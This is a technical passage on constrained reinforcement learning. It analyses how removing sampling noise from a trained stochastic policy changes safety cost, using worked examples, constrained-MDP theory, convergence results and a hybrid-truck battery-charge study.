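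The convexity condition applies to Q, not to the immediate cost. A cost such as a² is convex in the action, but Q also includes later costs, and the dynamics can make Q non-convex. In a linear system, Q is convex if the mean action is a linear function of the state, the noise level is constant, and the cost is jointly convex in state and action. Every later state is then a linear function of the present action plus noise, and a convex function of a linear function is convex.

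Outside such systems, convexity is hard to check and often false. For the robot that can pass an obstacle on either side, Q has a peak between two low regions. The requirement that μ(s) be the true mean also excludes most tanh-squashed and clipped policies. Checking a learned Q for convexity is also unreliable because the learned Q is an estimate and has errors, which are covered in "Action coverage and the reliability of learned cost estimates".

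### Noise that accumulates

Let x be a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane. At each step the policy steers back by a tenth of that distance, so its mean action is −0.1x, and sampling adds noise:

x′ = 0.9x + σε, with σ = 0.1

Each step that ends with |x| above 0.5 adds 1 to the safety cost. A vehicle that starts at the centre and takes the mean action stays there, so its safety cost is zero.

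With sampling, a single draw would have to be five standard deviations from its mean to push the vehicle from the centre into the hazard. If the vehicle returned to the centre before every step, this would happen about 0.0006 times per 1,000 steps. But deviations accumulate, because nine-tenths of each one remains at the next draw. In the long run the variance of x is σ²/(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.053, and its standard deviation is 0.23, so the edge of the hazard is only 2.18 standard deviations from the centre. The vehicle is beyond that edge 2.9% of the time, and the cost is about 29 per 1,000 steps. That exceeds a limit of 25, although the mean policy never enters the hazard.

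The result depends heavily on how quickly the policy corrects deviations:

| Share of a deviation left after one step | Long-run standard deviation of x | Sampled cost per 1,000 steps | Mean-policy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.0006 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.015 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 29 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.71 | 480 | 0 |

All four policies have the same σ, so we can infer little about the gap from the noise level in a training log without knowing how long disturbances persist in the system.

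The example also shows that the shortcut underestimates the size of the gap. If the engineer takes the recorded states in the third row, replaces each sampled action with the mean action, and computes the vehicle's position one step later, the vehicle would be in the hazard on about 15 steps per 1,000. This suggests a gap of −14, but the true gap is −29. The calculation removes the noise from one action at a time but still starts from positions that the noise of earlier actions produced, which the mean policy would not have reached.

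If each step instead has the smooth cost x², replacing the random actions with their mean cannot raise the expected cost, because the system is linear and the cost is convex. Each random draw adds σ² = 0.01 to that step's expected cost, 0.81 times as much to the next step's, and so on, for a total of about 0.053. Over 1,000 steps, the sampled policy's expected cost is about 53 and the mean policy's is zero. Counting only immediate costs would give a difference of 10. Halving σ cuts the smooth cost to a quarter, about 13, but cuts the yes/no cost from 29 to 0.013, because the edge of the hazard is then more than four standard deviations away.

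### Noise that frees the policy from a trap

Noise can also lower the safety cost by moving a robot out of a hazard. Suppose a wheeled robot is stuck in a shallow rut inside a hazard, where each step costs 1, with 500 steps of the episode left. The mean action there is zero, so under the mean policy the robot stays in the rut and incurs a cost of 500. Each sampled action has a 0.1 probability of pushing the robot out. Under the sampled policy, the robot therefore takes ten steps on average to get out, and the expected cost is about 10 if it doesn't return. Switching from sampled actions to the mean action raises the expected cost by about 490.

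The immediate cost is 1 whichever action the robot takes, so the effect of changing the action appears only in Q. Early in the 500 steps, V is 10 in the rut. Taking the mean action once and sampling afterwards costs 1 for the extra step and then 10, so Q is 11. Removing the noise for a single step therefore adds only 1 to the expected cost. However, the mean policy stays in the rut for all 500 steps, and the identity adds up the differences between Q and V at every step. These differences shrink near the end of the episode, when little time is left to escape, and their exact sum is 490.

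Averaging over training states misses nearly all of this gap, even with the correct Q. The sampled policy spends only about ten steps in the rut, and each contributes a difference of 1, so the predicted gap would be +10.

The average cost in training can be low even when a rare trap makes the mean policy's cost high. If 5% of episodes start in such a rut and the others cost nothing, the average cost is 0.5 for the sampled policy and 25 for the mean policy, which uses up the whole of a typical limit. Training also puts little pressure on the policy to fix the problem. If the policy learned to drive straight out, it would spend one step in the rut instead of ten with sampled actions, which would lower its average cost by only 0.45 per episode. The same change would lower the mean policy's average cost by about 25.

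A mean policy can also get trapped in a loop. If the environment is deterministic and the policy has no memory, a mean policy that returns to an earlier state repeats the same sequence of actions until the episode ends. Sampling actions breaks the loop. Randomness in the environment, such as wind or an uneven floor, can also break it, so a robot that gets stuck in a noiseless simulator may not get stuck in the real world.

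### Cliff walking

So far the mean function has been fixed, but noise also affects which mean function the policy learns. The classic example is in the chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* of Sutton and Barto's textbook (2018). An agent crosses a grid from a start square to a goal, and a cliff lies along the direct route. The agent moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. Each move has a reward of −1, except that stepping off the cliff has a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start.

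The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with probability 0.1 it picks an action at random. Sutton and Barto compare two ways of learning the values. After each move, Q-learning updates its estimate using the best action available in the next square, while Sarsa uses the action the agent takes there, even when that action is random.

Q-learning therefore learns the values of a policy without random moves, for which the best path is the shortest one, along the edge. While the agent is still exploring, it sometimes falls. It moves at random with probability 0.1, and a quarter of those moves go down, so the risk of falling is 2.5% at each square beside the cliff and about 22% over ten such squares. Sarsa's estimates include these falls, so it learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid. Even one row further from the edge, the agent falls only after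 two consecutive random moves down, and the risk over ten squares drops to about 0.6%. Sarsa collects more reward than Q-learning during training, even though Q-learning has found the better path for an agent that makes no random moves.

If each fall counts as a safety cost, switching off the random moves reduces both agents' cost to zero. The Q-learning agent fell often with random moves, so its gap is clearly negative. The Sarsa agent rarely fell even with them, so its gap is close to zero, but it still takes a detour around a danger that its own random moves had created.

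PPO-Lagrangian resembles Sarsa in that its cost critic learns the costs that follow when the policy keeps sampling its actions. It can therefore learn to stay farther from hazards than its mean policy would need to, by a distance that depends on the noise. Sutton and Barto note that if the probability of a random move gradually fell to zero, Sarsa and Q-learning would both end up on the path along the cliff edge. A Gaussian policy may likewise move closer to the hazard if its σ shrinks during training. That is harmless if the deployed system acts as precisely as the trained policy, but it leaves less room for sensor errors or wind.

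In the same chapter's example of a grid with a crosswind, Sarsa had learned an optimal 15-step route to the goal, but random moves with probability 0.1 kept the average episode at about 17 steps. If each step used one unit of energy, removing the random moves would give a gap of about −2.

### Sampled and deterministic evaluation in Atari games

Jang, Yang and Choi (2025), in *Stochastic Policies, Deterministic Minds*, evaluated the same trained networks with and without sampling. They trained 40 PPO agents, five on each of eight Atari games, for ten million steps each, and ran every agent for 100 episodes under each of eleven rules for choosing actions. One rule always takes the most probable action, and another samples from the policy as in training. Most of the others make the distribution sharper or flatter, for example by changing its temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution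 unchanged, and lower values concentrate it on the most probable actions.

The Atari experiment measured game scores, not safety cost. Atari actions are discrete button presses with no mean, so the deterministic policy takes the most probable action instead. The experiment shows how much switching to deterministic actions can matter over a long episode, but not how it would change the safety cost of a Gaussian policy.

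Jang and colleagues report that deterministic play was best in three games, and that some degree of randomness was better in the other five. For the execution gap this count is misleading, because it compares deterministic play with the best of ten alternatives. The relevant alternative is sampling as in training:

| Game | Most probable action | Sampled as in training | Best other random rule |
|---|---|---|---|
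| Alien | 1,008 | 1,056 | 1,106 |
| Boxing | 98.2 | 96.6 | 98.1 |
| Breakout | 154 | 205 | 242 |
| Enduro | 775 | 678 | 787 |
| Freeway | 21.4 | 22.0 | 22.1 |
| Kung Fu Master | 22,803 | 13,740 | 31,318 |
| Pong | 21.0 | 20.8 | 21.0 |
| Qbert | 3,894 | 2,405 | 3,778 |

In this comparison, deterministic play scores higher in five games and lower in three. Several differences are small and, with only five agents per game, could easily be due to the particular agents tested. The large differences go in both directions, as removing the randomness raised the score by about 60% in Qbert and 66% in Kung Fu Master but lowered it by 25% in Breakout.

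In Kung Fu Master, the score doesn't change steadily with the amount of randomness. A temperature of 0.1, which leaves only a little randomness, gave 31,318 points, more than either deterministic play or sampling as in training. A little noise may free an agent from a loop while more noise mainly causes mistakes. In Breakout, the scores fall into a low group and a high group, and the agents that sampled were less often in the low group, as one would expect if agents that played deterministically sometimes got stuck.

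Jang and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why randomness helped in some games. It may help the agent escape repetitive loops, or cope with situations that look the same on the screen but call for different actions. They did not count loops. According to their review, early evaluations of DQN, an algorithm that learned Atari games from the screen image, kept a small share of random actions, such as 5%, to stop the agent from looping. Later work mostly dropped them. To test the loop explanation in a safety task, one could record the states that the mean policy visits and check whether its cost comes from a few states in which it remains for hundreds of steps.

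## Cost limits that are best met by a randomised policy

In the examples so far, noise changed the cost by accident, for instance by pushing a vehicle out of its lane or a robot out of a rut. Randomness can also be useful when there is a cost limit, because a policy that sometimes takes a high-cost action and sometimes a low-cost one may earn more reward within the limit than any policy that always makes the same choice. Removing the randomness may then put the policy over its limit.

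### Two routes under one limit

Suppose a delivery robot chooses between two routes once per episode. The fast route has a reward of 10 and a cost of 40, the slow route has a reward of 4 and a cost of 5, and the limit on expected cost is 25. Always taking the fast route breaks the limit, so a deterministic policy has to take the slow route, for a reward of 4. Choosing between the routes with a fair coin gives an expected reward of 7 and an expected cost of 22.5. If the robot takes the fast route with probability p, its expected cost is 5 + 35p. This reaches the limit at p = 4/7, where the expected reward is highest, at about 7.43.

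Without a cost limit, choosing randomly between the routes could never beat always taking the fast one, since no average of their rewards, 10 and 4, exceeds 10. The limit rules out taking the fast route every time, but still allows taking it some of the time. Although the average cost is then 25, four in seven episodes cost 40. That may be acceptable if the cost is energy, but much less so if it is damage.

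If the policy takes its most probable action instead of sampling, it always chooses the fast route at p = 4/7, so the cost rises from 25 to 40 and the execution gap is +15. If training had stopped at p = 0.49, it would always choose the slow route. The cost would then fall from about 22 to 5, and the reward from about 6.9 to 4. A tiny change in p around 0.5 therefore determines whether the deterministic policy exceeds the cost limit or loses much of its reward.

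A Gaussian policy can behave in the same way. Suppose any steering command above zero leads onto the fast route and any command below zero onto the slow one. With a mean of μ = 0.18σ, the policy takes the fast route with probability 4/7, but the mean command always leads onto the fast route. Shrinking the noise doesn't reduce the gap if training keeps adjusting μ to stay at the limit. At σ = 0.01, the mean would be 0.0018 and the gap would still be +15.

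The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives an example of how much reward a deterministic policy can lose. An agent starts on the left or on the right, and only its first step counts. On the right it can only stay, which adds 1 to its reward and 1 to a safety score. On the left it can stay, which adds nothing to either, or move right, which adds 1 to its reward but subtracts 1 from its safety score. The average safety score must not be negative. If the agent starts on the left 51% of the time and always moves from there, its average safety score is −0.02, just below the limit. The only deterministic policy that meets the limit is to stay, which earns an average reward of 0.49. An agent that moves in 96% of its starts on the left also meets the limit, and earns an average of 0.98.

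The right amount of randomness also depends on where episodes start. If the agent starts on the left 80% of the time, it may move at most 25% of the time. Without a cost limit, a problem with finitely many states and actions has at least one deterministic policy that is optimal for every starting distribution.

### How much randomness a cost limit requires

In finite problems, meeting cost limits optimally takes very little randomisation. The classical result comes from Altman's textbook *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) uses two of the book's theorems to show that some optimal policy randomises at most as many times as there are constraints.

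Maximising expected reward under cost limits can be written as a linear program. Its variables are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting less because of discounting. Expected reward and cost are linear in these frequencies. Each state adds one equation, which balances arrivals against departures, and each cost limit adds one more. A linear program that has an optimal solution has one with at most as many non-zero variables as equations. If the policy visits every state, each state has at least one non-zero variable, for the action taken there. The number of extra actions, summed over all states, is therefore at most the number of cost limits.

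With a single limit, an optimal policy needs to randomise in only one state, between two actions. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves similarly that, for long-run average costs with K limits, it is never necessary to randomise in more than K states. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) notes that a policy that depends only on the current state may still have to randomise infinitely often over time, because it can keep returning to the same state. The paper also constructs optimal policies whose randomisation along any one trajectory is limited by the number of constraints.

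A Gaussian policy, by contrast, randomises in every state, mostly for exploration. The theory gives no reason to keep most of this noise after training, but setting σ to zero everywhere also removes the randomness at the one junction where the policy may need it.

The linear program can find a good randomised policy for a finite problem efficiently, but checking whether any deterministic policy satisfies a set of constraints is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in a reasonable time. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves this by turning a map of N towns into a decision problem in which an agent earns 1 whenever it leaves its home town. Two constraints require the agent's discounted total to equal what it would earn by returning home every N steps. A deterministic policy can meet them only by visiting every town once before returning, so checking feasibility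 means deciding whether such a round trip exists, which is a classic hard problem.

### When the state can replace the coin

Suppose the delivery robot starts at a random point along a line, with every point equally likely, and the starting point does not affect the cost or reward of either route. The robot could take the fast route if it starts in the first 4/7 of the line and the slow route otherwise. This policy is deterministic, but it has the same expected reward (7.43) and expected cost (25) as the biased coin, because the random starting point selects the fast route with the same probability as the coin.

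*Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (Feinberg and Piunovskiy, 2018) proves that in an atomless decision problem, every policy has a deterministic counterpart with exactly the same expected discounted reward and costs. This counterpart can be chosen so that its action depends only on the current state. A problem is atomless if no single state has a positive probability of being the starting state, or of being the next state after any given state and action. A robot's position has this property if small random disturbances blur it at every step. The theorem requires a fixed starting distribution and a finite number of rewards and costs, all bounded. The paper also proves a version without discounting for certain problems in which every episode eventually ends.

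If we plot expected reward against expected cost in the finite problem, the two deterministic route choices are isolated points, and randomising between them can reach any point on the line segment joining them. In an atomless problem, deterministic policies can reach every point that randomised policies can, because the policy can always base its choice on some detail of the state, such as a few tenths of a millimetre of position.

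This works only if the policy can observe that detail. It fails if the robot always starts from the same spot in a noiseless simulator, or if its sensors report only "at the depot". The threshold rule also depends on the starting distribution. If the deployed robot always starts in the first half of the line, the rule selects the fast route every time, at a cost of 40, while a real coin toss would keep the average cost at 25.

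For continuous control, the theorem means that a deterministic policy can earn as much reward within the cost limit as a randomised one, provided the system is noisy enough. But the theorem only establishes that such a deterministic policy exists, and the mean of a trained Gaussian policy may not be close to it.

In the delivery robot example, a Gaussian policy with μ = 0.18σ at every starting point has the same expected reward and cost as the threshold rule, so training on sampled actions does not favour either. Taking the mean of the Gaussian sends the robot down the fast route every time. The threshold rule would need a different mean function, one that is positive in the first 4/7 of the line and negative in the rest.

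### Guarantees for a mixture of training iterates

Similarly, the policy that a convergence theorem covers can differ from the one that an engineer saves at the end of training. Many theorems about Lagrangian (primal-dual) methods concern a mixture of all the policies that training produced, known as iterates. To deploy the mixture, the engineer would store every iterate and pick one at random. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out that storing them takes a lot of memory and that the cost guarantee holds only on average over the random pick. Any single iterate may violate the limit badly.

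In the Lagrangian objective with multiplier λ, the fast route scores 10 − λ(40 − 25) = 10 − 15λ and the slow route scores 4 − λ(5 − 25) = 4 + 20λ. At λ = 6/35, or about 0.17, both routes and every mixture of them score 7.43. The fast route scores higher below that value and the slow route scores higher above it, so even the ideal multiplier leaves the policy undetermined. Expecting it to determine the policy is a known mistake, which Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call the "scalarization fallacy" in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*.

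In practice the policy may keep switching between the two routes as the multiplier moves around this value. If four of every seven iterates take the fast route, the mixture has an average cost of 25, but the last iterate has a cost of 40 or 5, depending on when training stopped. Lu and colleagues give a similar example with one state and two actions, where a standard primal-dual method keeps oscillating while their own method settles on a solution that meets the constraint. Averaging the iterates' steering commands would not reproduce the mixture, since +1 and −1 average to zero, which follows neither route.

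Published training costs can hide the same problem, because an average over the final part of training, like the one Spoor and colleagues report, can be close to the limit even if the last policy's cost is far from it. An engineer who then deploys the mean action of the last policy replaces many iterates with one and sampled actions with the mean action, and only the second change produces the execution gap.

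Several methods now have guarantees for the last iterate. Ding and colleagues proved the first one with an explicit convergence rate for methods that update the policy and the multiplier together at the same constant step size. One of their two methods damps the oscillation by adding an entropy reward for randomness and a quadratic penalty on the multiplier. They add that training with a slightly stricter limit can ensure that the last policy meets the real limit. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) extends last-iterate convergence to any number of constraints, assuming that the algorithm can compute expected rewards and costs exactly. Lu and colleagues drop the common assumption that every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. Their fastest method of this type needs on the order of ε^−3.5 policy-gradient evaluations to come within ε of the best reward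 and of satisfying the constraints.

These guarantees don't cover removing the noise, because the last iterate is a single policy that still acts randomly. In the two-route problem, a method with a perfect last-iterate guarantee would end up taking the fast route with a probability of about 4/7. Always taking the most probable action, which is the fast route, would raise the cost to 40.

### Learning a deterministic policy directly

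One way to avoid the execution gap is never to train a random policy. Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*, introduce an algorithm called D-PGPD that does this. In each iteration it replaces the policy's action in state s with

π_new(s) = the action a that maximises A(s, a) − ‖a − π(s)‖² / (2η)

Here π(s) is the current action and A(s, a) is the advantage of action a, calculated after the multiplier has combined reward and cost, and including a small penalty on large actions. The last term keeps the new action close to the old one, and a larger step size η allows bigger changes. At the same time, D-PGPD raises or lowers the multiplier according to the expected cost of the current deterministic policy. Training therefore controls the cost of the kind of policy that will be deployed, and there is no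 noise to remove at the end.

The theory behind D-PGPD rests on four assumptions:

- The problem is atomless in Feinberg and Piunovskiy's sense.
- Some deterministic policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare.
- The combined action value, Q, is concave in the action, at least after subtracting a quadratic term.
- Q changes at a bounded rate as the action changes.

The first assumption ensures that the penalised problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one. Without it, the two values can differ. For example, if the delivery robot always starts from the same spot, the best deterministic policy within the limit earns 4, but the penalised problem's optimal value is at least 7.43 for every multiplier. Rozada and colleagues consider the assumption mild because physical systems usually have random disturbances.

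The concavity assumption is more restrictive. It holds for linear systems with concave quadratic rewards, but not for the robot that can pass an obstacle on either side or for the two-route example, where the value jumps as the steering command crosses zero. The convergence guarantee therefore does not cover many of the tasks where the execution gap is likely to be large.

If Q is concave without the extra quadratic term and D-PGPD can compute it exactly, its last policy comes within ε of the best reward and violates the constraint by at most ε after on the order of ε^−6 iterations. If it has to estimate Q from simulated trajectories, each iteration needs about ε^−12 of them, for a total of about ε^−18. Halving the permitted error multiplies that total by about 262,000. Rozada and colleagues acknowledge that the rate could be improved, but it was the first such rate for constrained problems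 with continuous states and actions.

Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, call this rate unsatisfactory and propose C-PG, which trains with noise and then switches it off. They also make two other objections to D-PGPD, both of which seem overstated. The first is that it handles only one constraint, but Rozada and colleagues say that they use one for simplicity and that their results extend to several. The second is that it relies entirely on randomness in the environment for exploration, but its sample-based version also tries varied actions. It estimates Q at state-action pairs drawn from a distribution chosen in advance, which has to cover the whole range of actions. This requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state and action, so the method would be hard to use on a physical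 robot.

Rozada and colleagues tested the sample-based version on two simulated problems. In the first, an agent had to reach a target point while keeping its speed down. In the second, a controller had to bring a moving fluid to rest with a limited total amount of control. They compared the method with PGDual, which also adjusts a multiplier, over 40,000 iterations in the first problem and 10,000 in the second. In both, the new method's oscillations died down and it settled on a policy that satisfied the constraint. PGDual achieved a similar average reward but kept oscillating and violated the constraint at the end. These results support the claim about the last iterate, but they provide little evidence about hazards with sharp edges, since the navigation problem penalises speed and the fluid problem limits total control effort.

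## What happens when the cost limit is enforced on sampled actions

Unlike the deterministic method of Rozada and colleagues, PPO-Lagrangian and most similar methods adjust the multiplier using only the costs of sampled actions, so it can be too high or too low for the mean policy. A multiplier that is too high keeps the policy farther from hazards than the mean action requires, while one that is too low puts little or no pressure on the policy to correct an unsafe mean action.

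### Excess caution

Suppose a robot's action sets its running speed directly. Its reward is its speed, and every step above 2 metres per second adds 1 to the safety cost. In an episode of 1,000 steps with a cost limit of 25, the sampled speed may exceed the threshold on 2.5% of steps. A Gaussian sample has a 2.5% chance of being more than 1.96 standard deviations (σ) above its mean, so training has to keep the mean speed at least 1.96σ below the threshold. With σ = 0.1 metres per second, the mean speed ends up at about 1.80 metres per second. When the mean action replaces the sampled actions, the robot runs at that speed on every step and its cost is zero, although it could run about 11% faster without exceeding the threshold.

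The distance grows with the number of action components. If six joints each have a threshold and a step counts as unsafe when any joint crosses its own, each mean has to stay about 2.64σ away.

It shrinks, and eventually changes sign, if the robot spends fewer steps near the hazard. The limit is 25 in every row of this table, and the reward always favours going further towards the hazard:

| Steps near the hazard | Violations allowed per step | Where training puts the mean | Mean-policy cost |
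|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 1.96σ outside | 0 |
| 100 | 25% | 0.67σ outside | 0 |
| 60 | 42% | 0.21σ outside | 0 |
| 40 | 62.5% | 0.32σ inside | 40 |
| 30 | 83% | 0.97σ inside | 30 |

All five policies have a sampled cost of exactly 25, so a training log would show them satisfying the constraint equally well. But the cost of each mean policy is either further below the limit than it needs to be or above it.

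Loosening the limit in training doesn't solve the problem, because no setting gives the mean policy a cost of 25, the amount allowed. With 1,000 steps near the hazard, the mean policy's cost is 0 for every sampled limit below 500 and 1,000 for every limit above 500. A sampled limit of 400 would recover most of the lost speed, but the robot would then commit 400 violations per training episode.

How much reward the policy loses by keeping the extra distance depends on the task. Spoor and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian under two limits, which gives a rough idea of the loss. On PointGoal1, lowering the limit from 25 to 10 cut the average return from 22.8 to 6.6. On PointCircle1, another navigation task, the returns were 41.8 and 42.4, so the stricter limit caused no measurable loss. If noise causes 15 of a policy's 25 violations, its mean path has to be about as safe as under a limit of 10,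 which would greatly reduce the return in the first task but not in the second.

Training can also reduce this caution on its own. A smaller σ lets the mean action move closer to the threshold at the same sampled cost, so the policy gradient tends to shrink σ. An entropy target like SAC's counteracts this.

### Lost pressure

The multiplier falls whenever the sampled cost is below the limit. In case A, the motor's mean command lies in the middle of a narrow band of dangerous speeds. Its sampled cost is 15.9 and its mean-policy cost is 100. With a limit of 25 and a step size of 0.035, the basic update rule lowers the multiplier by about 0.32 per batch, so a multiplier of 1 reaches zero after four batches. The policy update then depends on reward alone, even though the mean policy's cost is four times the limit.

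The update is meant to produce a fall towards zero, for example in *Goal-Oriented Bundle Management and Flow Control for Deep-Space Communications via Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (2026) describes a variant that replaces the usual linear penalty with a piecewise quadratic one. Below a threshold, the penalised objective differs from the plain reward objective only by an amount that is the same for every action, so cost does not affect which action training favours.

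The penalty disappears only if the sampled policy would stay within the limit without it. If moving towards the hazard earns more reward, the sampled cost rises as the multiplier falls, and the multiplier settles at a positive value where the sampled cost meets the limit. Even then, the multiplier penalises only the sampled cost, not the cost of the mean action.

Giving more weight to the worst episodes doesn't necessarily help. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) updates its multiplier using the average cost of the worst share of recent episodes instead of the average over all of them. It uses realised costs so that errors in the learned cost estimate cannot distort the multiplier. In the earlier example, 5% of episodes start in a rut that sampled actions escape after ten steps on average. The worst 5% of sampled episodes therefore have an average cost of 10, below the limit of 25,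 while the mean policy's cost in the same episodes is 500.

### The battery-charge study

Rownak and colleagues met the problem while training a controller for a heavy-duty hybrid truck. The truck has an electric drive and an engine that recharges the battery. At every step the controller decides whether the engine runs, how much power it delivers, and how much ammonia the exhaust system injects to remove nitrogen oxides. Six quantities, including fuel use, battery ageing and emissions, make up the objective. The only constraint applies at the end of the trip, when the battery charge must lie between 54.8% and 55.2%. The safety cost is thus a single number per episode, the distance of the final charge from this band:

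ξ = max(|x_T − 0.55| − 0.002, 0)

where x_T is the final charge as a fraction of capacity.

A single network handles many trade-offs between the six objectives because it takes their weights, called a preference, as an input. In each group of 48 training episodes, the truck follows the same drive cycle (a prescribed trip) under the same preference. The algorithm scores each episode by comparing its return with those of the rest of the group, without using a critic.

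Each drive cycle used in training has its own multiplier. The multiplier rises by 3% if any episode in the batch misses the band and otherwise falls by 1%, so it drifts upwards if more than about a quarter of updates contain a miss. Rownak and colleagues added a floor at 30% of the multiplier's maximum because, in their earlier version, long runs of successful batches drove the multiplier towards zero while the deterministic policy left the band.

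### A bound on the mean policy's violation

To relate the two violations, Rownak and colleagues treat the final charge as a function Φ of the whole sequence of continuous actions. The mean policy executes the sequence ū. The sampled policy executes ū + η, where the noise η has zero mean, is independent from step to step, and has covariance matrix Σₜ at step t. Φ is twice continuously differentiable, and C bounds the size of its second-derivative matrix. Their Theorem 2 then states

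ξ_mean ≤ ξ_sampled + ½ C Σₜ tr Σₜ

where ξ_sampled is the average violation over sampled actions, and tr Σₜ is the sum of the noise variances at step t. The last term is therefore an upper bound on the execution gap.

The proof uses the fact that the distance from a number to a band is a convex function. By Jensen's inequality, the violation of the average final charge is therefore at most the average violation, ξ_sampled. A Taylor expansion like the earlier one for a single decision shows that the average final charge differs from the mean policy's final charge by at most ½ C Σₜ tr Σₜ. Moving the final charge by some amount changes its distance from the band by no more than that amount, so the mean policy's violation is at most ξ_sampled + ½ C Σₜ tr Σₜ.

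If the final charge is a linear function of the actions, C is zero and the mean policy's violation is never larger than the sampled average. Otherwise, small effects can accumulate over a long trip. Over 3,000 steps with tr Σₜ = 0.01, the variances sum to 30, and the last term of the bound is 15C. That term is below the band's tolerance of 0.002 only if C is below about 0.00013. Suppose each step's effect on the charge has a curvature of 0.0001 and the effects add up. Each step then contributes at most 0.0000005, but the mean policy's final charge differs from the sampled average by 0.0015, three quarters of the tolerance.

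Real noise levels may be much higher. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) describes an earlier controller for the same kind of powertrain, with a trip of 3,605 steps. Its final log standard deviations were between about −0.8 and −1.5, or σ between 0.45 and 0.22. If both continuous actions had this much noise, C would have to be 12 to 48 times smaller than 0.00013 to give the same slack. The paper does not estimate C for its truck, so it is unknown whether the bound is near 0.002 there.

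A large bound means only that meeting the cost limit with sampled actions does not prove the policy will meet it with mean actions. It does not mean that the mean policy fails, a distinction Rownak and colleagues also make. The bound is one-sided, so the mean policy could be much safer than its sampled version.

The assumptions leave out two effects that may matter more than curvature. One comes from the decision to run the engine, which the theorem holds fixed. In practice, the policy samples this decision too, while a deterministic version would normally take the more probable option. If the probability of running the engine is 0.4 over a long stretch, the sampled policy charges the battery about 40% of the time and the deterministic policy never does. The difference in final charge could far exceed the bound.

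The other is feedback. The controller observes its situation at each step, so noise at one step changes its later mean actions, and the deviations from ū are no longer independent. The proof still works if Φ describes the final charge as a function of the noise alone, with the policy's reactions included. But C then also depends on the curvature of the neural network, and feedback could make C smaller by correcting deviations or larger by amplifying them.

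### Sampled success and mean-policy failures

Rownak and colleagues did ten training runs on four drive cycles, each with 600 policy updates and a random seed chosen in advance. They then tested the final policy of each run deterministically on six cycles under 32 preferences, without picking the best checkpoint. They did the same for a PPO-Lagrangian baseline that uses a learned value function but handles the terminal constraint in the same way.

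During the last fifty updates, 99.7% of the new method's sampled episodes and 99.9% of the baseline's ended in the band. These are the average numbers of preferences, out of 32, for which the deterministic policy ended in the band:

| Drive cycle | Used for training | New method | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-duty transient | yes | 23.2 | 15.9 |
| Recorded route 1 | yes | 31.7 | 27.9 |
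| Repeated highway | yes | 31.9 | 25.0 |
| Recorded route 2 | yes | 31.6 | 30.6 |
| Monitoring cycle | no | 28.5 | 28.1 |
| Recorded route 3 | no | 26.7 | 5.1 |

The largest contrast, 26.7 against 5.1, is weak evidence of an execution gap. The sampled success rates come from the training cycles, whereas route 3 was new to both policies. The comparison therefore changes the route as well as removing the noise, and without sampled episodes on route 3 we can't tell how much each contributed. Many of the misses were also small, with a baseline median of 0.30 percentage points of charge on this route, so the number of failures makes the result look worse than the size of the misses does.

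The repeated highway cycle gives stronger evidence because it was part of training. In two of the ten baseline runs, the deterministic policy ended 0.7 to 8.2 percentage points below the band for 26 and 30 of the 32 preferences, although more than 99.7% of sampled episodes on that cycle had succeeded. These two runs account for most of the baseline's shortfall on the highway. The comparison is still not exact, because training drew preferences at random and the test used a fixed set, but such a small difference seems unlikely to explain misses of several percentage points. The engine switch is a plausible cause, since a deterministic policy that rarely selects the less probable "on" would end with too little charge. Rownak and colleagues do not separate the switch's effect from that of the continuous noise.

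Both methods use the same multiplier floor, so comparing them does not test the floor's effect. The highway failures show that a mean policy can fail badly even with a floor. The methods differ in how they judge their training episodes, and the learned value function may have made the baseline less reliable. Tuning may also explain the difference, because Rownak and colleagues copied the baseline's shared settings from the new method's configuration and did not tune the baseline further. All of this evidence comes from one preprint and one simulated powertrain.

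### What the ablations show about the floor

Rownak and colleagues also trained versions with one part changed at a time, but ran each version only once. In the version without the floor, the multipliers fell by 1% per update after the sampled policy began to pass, ending at 2% to 11% of their initial values. In that run, the deterministic policy, tested with equal weights on all six objectives, was in the band on all six cycles only during a stretch of 20 updates. This is direct evidence that the multiplier can decay while the mean policy is failing. The multiplier also recovers slowly. It rises by 3% per update with violations, so a multiplier that has dropped to 5% of its former value needs about 100 such updates to return.

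It is less clear whether the floor helps. With floors between 5% and 75% of the maximum, all six cycles stayed in the band for stretches of 0 to 200 updates, so at least one run with a floor did no better than the run without one. Changing the floor's level did not affect whether the final policy passed on all cycles. Each setting was run only once, so random variation between runs could explain much of this.

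Changing the test for raising the multiplier did visibly affect the final policy. In the base version, the multiplier rose only if the average violation exceeded 2% of the tolerance. When any violation could raise it, the final charge on a cycle outside training moved into the band, at 54.81% and 54.92% for two floor levels, compared with 54.33% to 54.68% under looser tests. Under the looser tests, the multipliers were at their floors for over 97% of the last 100 updates, and the floor alone was evidently too weak a penalty to bring the charge into the band.

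The largest failures appeared when Rownak and colleagues removed the shaping, a set of extra penalties that guide the charge towards the band before the trip ends. The multipliers rose to their maximum and around 88% of sampled training episodes still succeeded, but the deterministic policy ended up to 12 percentage points below the band and missed it on all six cycles with equal weights. A high multiplier is therefore not sufficient, because it only sets how heavily a violation is penalized. The policy also needs a signal about which of several thousand earlier actions caused the violation.

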